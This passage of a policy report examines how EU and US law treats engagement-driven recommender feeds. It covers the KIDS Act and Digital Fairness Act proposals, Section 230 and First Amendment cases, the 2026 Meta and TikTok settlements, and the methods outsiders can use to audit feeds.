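Authorities can judge a practice by its effect on vulnerable people rather than on the average consumer. Besides age and disability, the proposal would recognise people as vulnerable because of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical, because exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

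A woman with an eating disorder would probably meet the new test. Someone who is tired at one in the morning probably would not, even though a recommender could learn that this is when she finds it hardest to stop. The gravity threshold makes sense for a shop assistant, who cannot see how every customer is feeling, but it is harder to defend for a company whose software adapts to each user's weak moments.

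### What the KIDS Act would add

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, became known mainly for its age limit. Children under 15 would not be allowed to open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms with certain risky features, but parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the child could use this account for at most one hour a day, and parents could shorten that limit but not extend it.

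A recommender that uses profiling counts as a risky feature, as do livestreaming to an open audience and contact with strangers. In principle, a platform could avoid the age limit by removing all such features. Dreyer notes that every platform with a large audience now has at least one, so in practice the limit would apply to all large platforms. Younger children could use some video services through a parent's account, but with recommendations and search switched off.

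For recommenders, the design rules may matter more than the age limit because they would protect everyone under 18. Article 9 would ban social media and video platforms from using any design or practice that is "intended or likely" to encourage minors to use them compulsively or excessively. According to Galissaire, these designs include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and rewards for posting. The words "or likely" mean that a company could break the rule without intending to, which avoids the difficulty of proving what the designers of a self-learning system intended.

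The proposal would also require recommenders to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors, according to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026). Users give these signals without meaning to express a preference, for example by lingering on a video. The requirement closely resembles what the Commission wants from TikTok, but it would be a general rule for the platforms covered rather than a remedy for one company's breach.

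The European Parliament had gone further and asked for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Its *Protection of minors online* (2025) records that it adopted a resolution on the subject by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions. The ban could cover likes and comments as well as implicit signals. This matters for posts that provoke quarrels, because a furious reply is deliberate and might not count as an implicit signal.

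The design rules would apply to every user unless the platform had established that she was over 18, so an adult who prefers a calmer feed could get one by declining to prove her age. Platforms would have a strong reason to check the age of as many adults as possible, because they could then show those adults more engaging feeds. These checks would require platforms to collect more information about people.

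Neither proposal is law. Wery (2026) stresses in *KIDS Act* that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to examine and adopt the KIDS Act and may change it. The same is true of the Digital Fairness Act. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog considers short for a law that would require companies to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

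### On or off by default?

If both proposals passed unchanged, a video app would have to avoid autoplay that encourages excessive use by a 17-year-old. Once that user turned 18, the app could turn autoplay on by default and leave her to turn it off. Much of the dispute over the Digital Fairness Act is about whether such features should also be off by default for adults.

Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, rejected turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. The concern about consumer experience has some force, because many people like a playlist that continues by itself while they cook, and they would have to turn that feature on in every app. The concern about business models is weaker, because an effective rule against addictive design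 has to disrupt any income that depends on viewing people do not want.

Critics reply that hardly anyone will use the switch. Meta's experience with like counts supports them, since almost nobody hid the counts when they were shown by default. But this does not show which default people would prefer if they thought about it. When the counts were hidden by default, about two-thirds of people turned them back on, so many will use a switch if they care enough about the feature.

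Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because respondents chose to take part and the figure leaves out everyone who opposed action. Even among supporters of action, a large minority did not choose opt-in.

She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules rather than the companies. The proposal offers some protection against this. Sibony and colleagues list a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new duties, and the blacklist covers repeated attempts to reverse a refusal. A company that hid the switch five menus deep, or asked every evening whether the user wanted autoplay back, would risk breaking the law, but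 it could still lawfully rely on people never looking for the switch.

Domínguez de Olazábal also wants the text to stop companies from using Article 17 as a defence against Article 10. A manipulative feature should already be illegal under Article 10, whether or not users can turn it off, but a company could cite the switch it provides under Article 17 as proof that it respects their choice. Her proposal seems reasonable, because a switch helps only people who know they are being influenced and can resist long enough to open the settings.

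Some critics would go beyond defaults. In a May 2026 policy brief, published before the proposal, DSA Observatory (2026) urged the EU to add unacceptable addictive practices to the blacklist, alongside manipulative and deceptive ones. A ban would protect people who never change their settings, but it would also take the feature away from those who want it. It therefore suits practices that hardly anybody would choose, such as a reward that disappears if a user misses one day, though autoplay is harder to put in that group.

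EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok took the opposite view in the public consultation, arguing that existing EU law already addresses these harms. EPC grants that this argument has "surface appeal", since the DSA and consumer law both forbid deceptive practices. But the DSA does not cover streaming services, and its application to addictive design is still disputed. After almost three years, the Commission's main case on the subject has produced only preliminary findings, which TikTok rejects. A clear rule about autoplay would be quicker to enforce than a duty to reduce systemic risks, even if the two overlap.

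A compromise would be to have no default and require the app to ask each new user whether she wants videos to start by themselves, give both answers equal prominence and remember her choice. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept the screen-time limits they were offered, which suggests that many people will use a control they do not have to search for. Users could tolerate one question about autoplay, but if every new app asked a dozen about notifications, scrolling and rewards, the questions would soon turn into the cookie banners that Domínguez de Olazábal fears. Regulators would therefore have to reserve this method for the few features that matter most.

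### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers recommenders that learn from behaviour, because its definition of an AI system includes software that infers how to produce recommendations. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

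The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what a feed does. A false "one room left" notice that costs a traveller €20 would not qualify, and neither would a wasted evening. The weight-loss feed might, if it made an eating disorder worse, but showing that the app used a purposefully manipulative technique would be difficult when its designers wanted only longer viewing. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities seems more likely to apply, because it covers systems that distort behaviour even if this was not their objective. But the vulnerability must come from a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, so the ban would not cover the woman's low mood on a particular evening.

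Where the AI Act's ban applies, it is stricter than the DSA. It forbids companies from using the AI system at all, while the DSA requires platforms to take reasonable measures to reduce the systemic risks they find. The maximum fine is also higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The ban could therefore serve as a backstop for the worst cases, but it is not a general rule for feeds.

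### What civil law could add

All these rules rely mainly on public authorities for enforcement. A fine goes to the public budget, so a girl who bought overpriced mascara because a platform targeted her insecurity gets nothing from it. Civil law deals with her own legal position, and Grisse asks where it already protects private autonomy and where Europe needs new rules.

She distinguishes hidden criteria from exploited weaknesses, and each calls for a different reform. Existing disclosure duties largely address hidden criteria, but they do not help the girl. Protecting the girl would require a rule against using her insecurity, or a way out of the contract afterwards.

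Consumers can already seek compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract when an unfair commercial practice has harmed them. The Digital Fairness Act would make these remedies easier to obtain, because a breach of its specific duties, including Article 17, would automatically count as unfair. The proposal bans only advertising that profiles known minors or uses sensitive data, such as data about health. The Commission once considered going further. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Under the proposal, an advertiser who knew the girl was 16 could not target her by profiling, but might be able to target a woman of 19 after inferring that she felt unattractive.

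Either of them would also find it hard to prove her case. She knows what she bought and perhaps how she felt, but only the platform has the records that show why the advertisement appeared at that moment. Courts could require the platform to show that it had not used her mood if she first presented some evidence that it had. Without such a rule, a right to cancel the contract would mostly help people whose platform had explicitly recorded why it showed them the advertisement.

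## Can US law hold platforms liable for what they recommend?

An American who thinks a feed has harmed her can sue the company and, if the judge lets the case proceed, demand internal records that a European consumer would find hard to get. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on research and messages obtained this way. But many cases end before that stage because platforms have two legal protections. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, which may include how a company orders a feed.

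### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy removed some posts and so behaved like a publisher. A service that removed nothing would have been less likely to be held liable. Congress overturned that rule the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user lies about her neighbour online, the neighbour can sue her but not the platform.

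A recommender decides who sees a post as well as hosting it. Platforms argue that this is still publishing. The law's wording gives them some support, because its definitions cover software that picks, chooses and organises content. Critics answer that Congress was thinking of message boards in 1996, not of software that learns which videos keep a child watching. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, but decided it without ruling on whether the law protects recommendations.

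### Is a feed speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove posts or lower their rank. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court reasoned that such choices "give the feed a particular expressive quality" (quoted in Kosseff, 2026, *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*).

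The majority did not decide the legal status of feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a platform expresses anything when its algorithm shows people what it predicts they will like.

No large feed fits that description entirely. X's model learns its predictions from behaviour, but people choose how much weight each prediction gets. Meta's emergency changes around the 2020 election, which demoted unreliable news, were clearly editorial. A court could still consider such rules separately and ask whether the rest of the ranking, which is optimised only for engagement, is speech. Choosing the weights involves a value judgement, but not every value judgement is speech. Few people would say, for example, that a supermarket expresses an opinion by putting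 sweets beside the till.

### Whose speech is a recommendation?

Companies have reason to describe a feed as their own expression when they invoke the First Amendment and as other people's posts when they invoke Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. The video, recommended on her "For You" page, showed a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died after attempting it. The court reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, then the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. It added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. The ruling let her mother's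 lawsuit continue but did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist murdered M.P.'s father, the pastor Clementa Pinckney, and eight other people at a church in Charleston in 2015. M.P. argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer by showing him racist material. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing, with or without an algorithm. It also found that she had not plausibly alleged that Facebook caused the murders.

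The Third Circuit's reasoning is appealing but not fully convincing. A newspaper that prints readers' letters expresses itself by choosing them, and it also publishes somebody else's words. Congress passed Section 230 to remove the liability that normally comes with such choices, so a feed can be both the platform's expression and other people's speech. However, Anderson's mother objected to TikTok sending the video to a ten-year-old who had not asked for it, rather than to TikTok merely hosting it. A law that shields platforms from lawsuits over hosting videos could still work without protecting such recommendations.

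Plaintiffs who overcome Section 230 may still lose under the First Amendment. In a 2025 case about the racist shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, a New York appeals court said that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, the First Amendment protects them. It called this a "heads I win, tails you lose" position in the platforms' favour. A plaintiff could reply that the feed only responds to users' behaviour and so falls outside *Moody*. But if the feed expresses nothing, it is hard to call it TikTok's own speech, which was the basis for denying Section 230 immunity in *Anderson*.

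### Suing over the design

Most plaintiffs now try to avoid the question by suing over a platform's design rather than its users' posts. An important precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men died in a car crash after driving at more than 100 miles an hour, and two of their families argued that the filter had encouraged them to speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case proceed. It reasoned that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on anything a user had posted.

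Thousands of people, school districts and states have since sued social media companies over features that they say make young people use the apps compulsively. According to Fortune (2026), the states' case against Meta concerned features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes and appearance-altering filters. The states also accused Meta of hiding research that linked Instagram to depression and poor body image, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Each type of claim relies on a different argument for why Section 230 does not apply.

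| Claim | Accusation | Why Section 230 might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | The company built features that encourage compulsive use | It designed the features itself |
| Failure to warn | It knew of a risk and did not tell users | It could have warned them without changing any post |
| Deception | It described its product as safer than its own research suggested | The misleading statements were its own |
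| Children's data | It collected data without parental consent | The claim is about collecting data rather than publishing |

In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the combined lawsuits, examined the personal-injury claims feature by feature. She allowed claims over filters, weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. But she ruled that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement, although the companies might still have had to warn users about them. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge handling similar cases in California's state courts, took a broader view and allowed a negligence claim.

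Critics of design claims object that design features have no effect without posts. Nobody would keep scrolling through blank posts, so a claim over infinite scroll may really be about what people posted. Plaintiffs can answer that if two apps show a girl the same videos in the same order, and she watches for an hour longer on the one with autoplay, the videos cannot explain the extra hour.

The design argument works less well for ranking. If one app fills a child's feed with weight-loss videos and another fills it with baking videos, the difference in harm comes from what the videos contain. A plaintiff could instead attack the ranking objective, arguing that a careful company would not rank any child's feed by viewing time, whatever the videos were about. That argument is better, but it would probably have failed as a design claim under Gonzalez Rogers's ruling. Design claims therefore suit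 complaints about autoplay and notifications better than complaints about recommended content.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the personal-injury cases to reach a jury verdict was in Kuhl's court. On 25 March 2026 jurors found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million (*Two verdicts in two days*, 2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, said that she had become addicted to the platforms as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

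To find a company negligent under California law, jurors must decide that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. They do not have to decide whether social media harms teenagers in general. This makes a lawsuit better suited than an experiment to cases where a feed may seriously harm a few people but do little harm to everyone else. But a jury considers only one person, whose life has many other influences, and cannot observe how that life would have gone without Instagram.

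The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube did the same a few days later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). An appeals court could still decide that the claims were about other people's posts, which would overturn the verdict regardless of what the jurors thought of the evidence.

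Six million dollars is trivial for either company. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, and even that is only 0.025% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. The danger for the platforms is the number of cases. By August, the combined federal litigation alone included about 2,400, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each ended in a $6 million award, the defendants would owe $14.4 billion.

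Meta appealed to stop the federal cases, citing Section 230. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled that it could not hear the appeal yet, because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company with immunity could have appealed before trial and kept its internal documents out of court, whereas one with only a defence may win in the end, but only after jurors and journalists have read its employees' emails.

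Plaintiffs do not always win. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). In the federal litigation, though, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school-district case in May, and the next, brought by the schools of Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027 (The Tech Oversight Project's *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026)). The settlements avoid a verdict but leave the law on ranking as unclear as it was.

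### State laws on personalised feeds

Some states have tried to regulate the ranking directly. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids platforms from showing minors feeds that select or order other users' posts based on information about the minor or their device, unless a parent consents. Minors can still search for posts and read those from accounts they follow. At first the ban covered only users a platform knew were minors. From January 2027, platforms must establish that a user is an adult before showing such a feed without parental consent.

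The trade association NetChoice challenged the law on behalf of the big platforms. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit let the rule on feeds stand for the time being, partly because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how each company's system works. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Kosseff quotes its conclusion that this was "not the least restrictive way" to protect their mental health. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually be the least restrictive way to achieve its purpose.

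Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that its personalised feeds are "edited compilations" of other people's speech, the kind of expression that *Moody* protects. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge saw a personalised feed for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than protected speech. That view puts the feeds close to the category that *Moody* left open. In September the companies asked an appeals court to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

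A mirror is a poor description of these feeds. X can change a user's feed by changing how much weight it gives to replies, even if her interests stay the same, and Epstein and colleagues found that X tended to promote posts expressing values that mattered less to the user. The judge may still be right about the law, because a feed can distort someone's interests to increase viewing time without the company trying to tell her anything. The companies would have a better case for the parts of their ranking that apply written standards, such as a rule against promoting bullying.

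Teenagers may have a right to receive a personalised feed even if the company has no right to personalise it. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) makes this argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Meta's challenge. California can reply that the posts remain available to anyone who looks for them. That is a good answer for a boy who likes football, but a weaker one for someone like Ellie House, who learned about herself from recommendations she had not searched for. Under the California law, she would have needed her parents' permission at 15 to receive such recommendations on a social network.

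New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in June 2024. It also requires parental consent for personalised feeds, and for notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. It takes effect only 180 days after the state's attorney general completes detailed rules, and she did not publish a draft until September 2025.

Both laws rely on parental consent, whereas the EU's proposed KIDS Act would set a general rule. A parent who knows little about recommenders may just agree, especially when a child says that everyone else has the normal feed. But consent lets families who have thought about it and want the recommendations keep them, which probably makes the laws easier to defend in court than a ban.

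### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' own case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. Fifty-one attorneys general joined the settlement, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). The California Attorney General's office gives the same total in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, miscounted them as 52 on the day. Texas made a separate deal for $1 billion, which is why some reports put the sum at $18 billion rather than $17 billion. New Mexico and Florida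 stayed out.

Meta guaranteed the states $12 billion over ten years. It will pay about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. The guaranteed sum averages $1.2 billion a year, or 1.4% of Facebook's 2020 revenue, and the company has grown a great deal since. Florida's attorney general said the other states had settled for "peanuts".

The agreement takes the form of a consent judgment, which a court can enforce once a judge has approved it. For users under 18, its main terms are:

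- a daily limit of two hours by default, which only a parent can raise
- a block on using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. by default
- hidden like counts, and muted notifications during school hours, both by default
- the option of a chronological feed without personalisation, and of switching off autoplay
- prompts that encourage users to take a break
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up.

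If Meta's rivals join, the night block will get longer and the daily limit shorter. Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set accuracy. An independent auditor will check its compliance for five years.

#### What it leaves alone

The settlement does not require Meta to change what its recommender optimises. A girl who spends 50 minutes a day on Instagram could more than double her use before reaching the two-hour limit, and Meta would earn advertising income from every extra minute. For a girl who spends three hours a day on it, the limit removes an hour. The night block may also do more for her sleep than any change to the ranking would.

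The deal also leaves infinite scroll in place, one of the omissions that Jennifer King, a privacy specialist at Stanford, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix. The prompts to take a break may help a little, but autoplay stays on unless the teenager switches it off or a parent requires it to be off.

The same is true of the personalised feed. Researchers at KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, object that leaving it on by default puts the burden on young people and their parents. They cite Meta data showing that fewer than 1% of its young American users were under parental supervision and fewer than 2% used some of its other safety tools. If the chronological feed is no more popular, more than 98% of teenagers will keep the engagement ranking. The choice of feed affects how long people spend on a platform as well as what they see. In the 2020 experiment, a chronological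 feed cut adults' time on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a tenth.

Hidden like counts should reach far more teenagers, since Meta found that about a third of people left the counts hidden when that was the default. The two-hour limit is even stronger, because a teenager cannot remove it alone. The states used defaults for almost everything except the ranking, perhaps because Meta would not give that up or because the states doubted they could win a change to it at trial.

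### TikTok's deal with Alabama

In September 2026 TikTok settled with a single state, Alabama, which had also signed the agreement with Meta.

| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Other party | 51 attorneys general | Alabama |
| Guaranteed payment | $12 billion | $116.2 million |
| Conditional payment | About $5 billion | $183.8 million |
| Condition | TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms | Enough other states settle with TikTok |

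Some of TikTok's promises repeat the wording of Meta's, but Keller, who compared the two documents, considers TikTok's commitments "pretty weak". Under Meta's deal, the states get more money if TikTok accepts obligations equivalent to Meta's, so they have a reason to demand strict terms from TikTok. TikTok's deal, by contrast, gives Alabama a reason to want other states to settle with TikTok. If those states use Alabama's agreement as a model, its weaker terms could spread, and $5 billion for the states would depend on whether those terms still counted as equivalent to Meta's.

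Alabama could receive $300 million in all, while Oregon, which has somewhat fewer people, expects more than $125 million from Meta, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026). The difference is smaller than it looks, because Alabama is guaranteed only 39% of its money, compared with about 70% for the states that settled with Meta.

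### Rules made by private agreement

Keller objects mainly to how the states obtained these rules. Congress has not acted, and in her view the First Amendment bars many of the laws that states have proposed. A settlement looks like a way around this, because a company can agree to rules that no legislature could impose. The public has no say in the negotiations, and the teenagers whose accounts will change have no real chance to challenge the result.

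Like counts are the clearest example. The Ninth Circuit stopped California from making platforms hide them by default, and a year later California's attorney general got Meta to agree to do so in a settlement. Kosseff calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government could not itself restrict. The settlement describes Meta's consent as voluntary, but Meta had warned that the litigation could cost it up to $1.4 trillion. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use the power of the state to suppress views they dislike, in a case about a New York regulator who had pressed insurers and banks to drop the National Rifle Association.

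That comparison is only partly fair. The regulator was accused of making threats in private, whereas Meta faced a public trial with a judge who could have rejected the states' claims. Every defendant settles under some pressure, and a rule against such settlements would force states to take every case to a final judgment. Kosseff is more persuasive when he argues that Meta can give up its own rights but not those of its users. The settlement requires Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to material about subjects such as eating disorders, and an imprecise filter could hide advice on recovery along with weight-loss videos.

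Meta cannot identify teenagers without checking everyone's age, so EFF (2026) expects it to collect more personal data from users of all ages. EFF adds that the agreement does not stop states from using this data for other law enforcement. Kosseff worries about people who need to speak anonymously. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but minors have no right to that material, whereas most of what they see on Instagram is lawful for them.

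Keller also finds no precedent for a corporation paying state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors. The American tobacco settlement of 1998 came fairly close. It let cigarette companies reduce their payments if they lost market share to firms outside the deal, except in states that had passed and enforced laws making those firms set money aside. But legislatures passed those laws, which dealt with money rather than product design. Meta presents its condition as a way to protect teenagers who would otherwise move to another app. Meta (2026) calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures and says the protections will only be "truly effective" if they do. Some evidence supports this concern, since people who lost their ranked feed in the 2020 experiment spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. But a company that wanted its rivals to bear the same costs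 would make the same argument.

The states and many child-safety groups think the results justify the method. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that Meta had put profit above young people's well-being and that the deal forces it to rebuild core parts of its apps. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told Bansal and Hendrix that young people had been demanding these protections for years. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, argued that by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that the law can regulate its design. That goes too far, because Meta denied the allegations and a company can agree to a rule for its own reasons without conceding that anyone had the power to impose it.

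Others who want stricter rules object for a different reason. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which sues technology companies, thinks the deal relies too much on parents and too little on changing default algorithms that keep children from leaving. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also considers it weaker than what his state is seeking, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement ends the claims of the states that signed, but it does not prevent efforts like New Mexico's, and people and school districts can continue to sue.

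Teenagers in 2026 will at least get a night block without waiting years for an appeals court to rule, which seems a real benefit. The states could have kept it and avoided much of the criticism by dropping the payment that depends on Meta's competitors and leaving out the terms on lawful content, which raise the hardest questions about speech.

### What Congress could change

A federal law would at least go through public debate. The Kids Online Safety Act, which was pending in the Senate in August according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement*, would give platforms a duty of care towards minors, requiring them to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use when designing features.

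The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, deals with recommendations more directly. It would require large social media companies to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable bodily injury or death, and would remove Section 230 protection from those that do not. Nylah Anderson's mother could use such a law. The woman with the weight-loss feed might be able to use it too if she ended up in hospital, but probably not if the videos only made her miserable. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

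Congress can settle the disagreement between the Third and Fourth Circuits by rewriting Section 230, but it cannot change the First Amendment by ordinary law. A company sued under either bill could still argue that its ranking is speech. The courts would then have to answer the question that *Moody* left open, and they would need to know how much of a particular feed comes from the company's own standards and how much from its users' behaviour.

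## How can outsiders check what a recommender does?

A judge trying to separate a company's own standards from its users' behaviour would need evidence of how a particular feed works, as would a regulator who suspects that the feed harms teenagers. The company holds most of this evidence, but outsiders have six main ways to get some of it.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
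|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How the feed responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | How many real users behave that way |
| Data donated by users | What some real people saw or watched | What they would have seen under another ranking |
| Browser tools that alter a feed | How a different ranking affects the people who use it | What happens in phone apps, or when everyone's feed changes |
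| Published code | Which signals the ranking can use and how it combines them | What the live system does with them |
| Internal documents disclosed in court | What the company knew, tested and decided | Whether the documents are typical or still current |
| Experiments run with the platform's help | How a change affects large, randomly assigned groups | Anything the platform declines to test |

Test accounts give researchers a lot of control. For example, researchers can set up pairs that differ only in stated age, and run enough pairs to rule out chance as the reason for any difference in recommendations. But the accounts may not behave like real people, an objection TikTok raised to Amnesty's tests.

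In the EU, anyone can ask a platform for a copy of their personal data and donate it to researchers, who can then study what happens to real users. But a viewing history may leave out the videos the person could have chosen instead. Small samples can also miss rare harms. If one teenager in 1,000 gets a feed full of videos about suicide, a random sample of 1,000 teenagers has a 37% chance of including none of those affected. Because donors volunteer, the real chance could be higher or lower. The platform could search its own records for every such feed.

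Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company knew. Without them, the public would not have learned that Facebook's data scientists had found problems with its 2018 ranking. But lawyers choose the documents that help their case, and a company that expects its internal messages to be used in court has a reason to discourage employees from writing down their worries.

Experiments run with a platform's help can be much larger than those that rely on a browser extension, and they can include phone apps. However, they make researchers dependent on the company. During the 2020 election study, for example, Meta made emergency changes to the ranking while academics were testing it.

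Outsiders usually need more than one method to check a serious accusation. They can use test accounts to show that a feed can fill up with sad videos, but they need records from real users to find out how often this happens. Only an experiment can show whether a different ranking would leave those users better off.

### Why published code settles little

Nobody can work out from X's published code what a given user will see, because the probabilities in the scoring formula come from a trained model. X could retrain that model on different data and change every feed without editing the code. The live settings may also differ from the published ones.

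A feed that rewards viewing time can fill up with sad videos even if its code contains no rule about sadness. Releasing code that never mentions sadness would therefore not answer the Commission's complaint about rabbit holes on TikTok.

Outsiders can use published code to check what a company has said about its recommender. Readers of X's code found that a former head of product had overstated the bonus for a friend's reply. Researchers can also use code to decide what to test. For example, if the code includes a term for viewing time, they could create accounts that linger on posts but never like them.

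Someone has to run a recommender to find out what it does. An inspector could feed invented users into the trained model and record what it recommends to each. She would need the model, a stock of real posts and the current settings. A company has some good reasons not to publish all of that, since competitors could copy the model and it might reveal something about the people whose behaviour trained it. Both reasons are weaker when the inspector is bound to secrecy. The DSA gives special access to auditors, researchers and regulators.

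### Yearly audits under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including those on risk assessment and recommenders, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to set out how it will make them or to justify refusing. It must later publish the audit report and its own risk assessment, but it may remove confidential information.

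The company chooses and pays its auditor. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result and bars auditors that have advised the company on the same matters during the previous year, but an auditor that hopes to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient.

Some auditors do contradict their clients. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub, which also counts as a very large platform, again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Pornhub had kept its policy after the first bad rating. An auditor cannot fine a platform, so a negative opinion has an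 effect only if the Commission acts on it or the company fears that it will.

A larger weakness of the audits is that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe, as Scott and Jahangir point out. TikTok, for example, counted 75.7 million videos it had labelled as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. It was unclear whether this covered all such videos on the platform, so the figure could reflect thorough work or a small part of the problem. A count of the sad videos a recommender had demoted would be just as hard to interpret without a count of those it still showed.

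An auditor can easily confirm that a platform offers a feed without profiling. It is much harder to confirm that measures against rabbit holes are "effective", because the DSA does not specify how large a reduction is enough.

### Researchers' access to data

Academics once relied on the data platforms chose to share. Twitter, under Elon Musk, ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will now be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work.

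Article 40 of the DSA replaces this goodwill with two legal routes, both limited to research on systemic risks in the EU:

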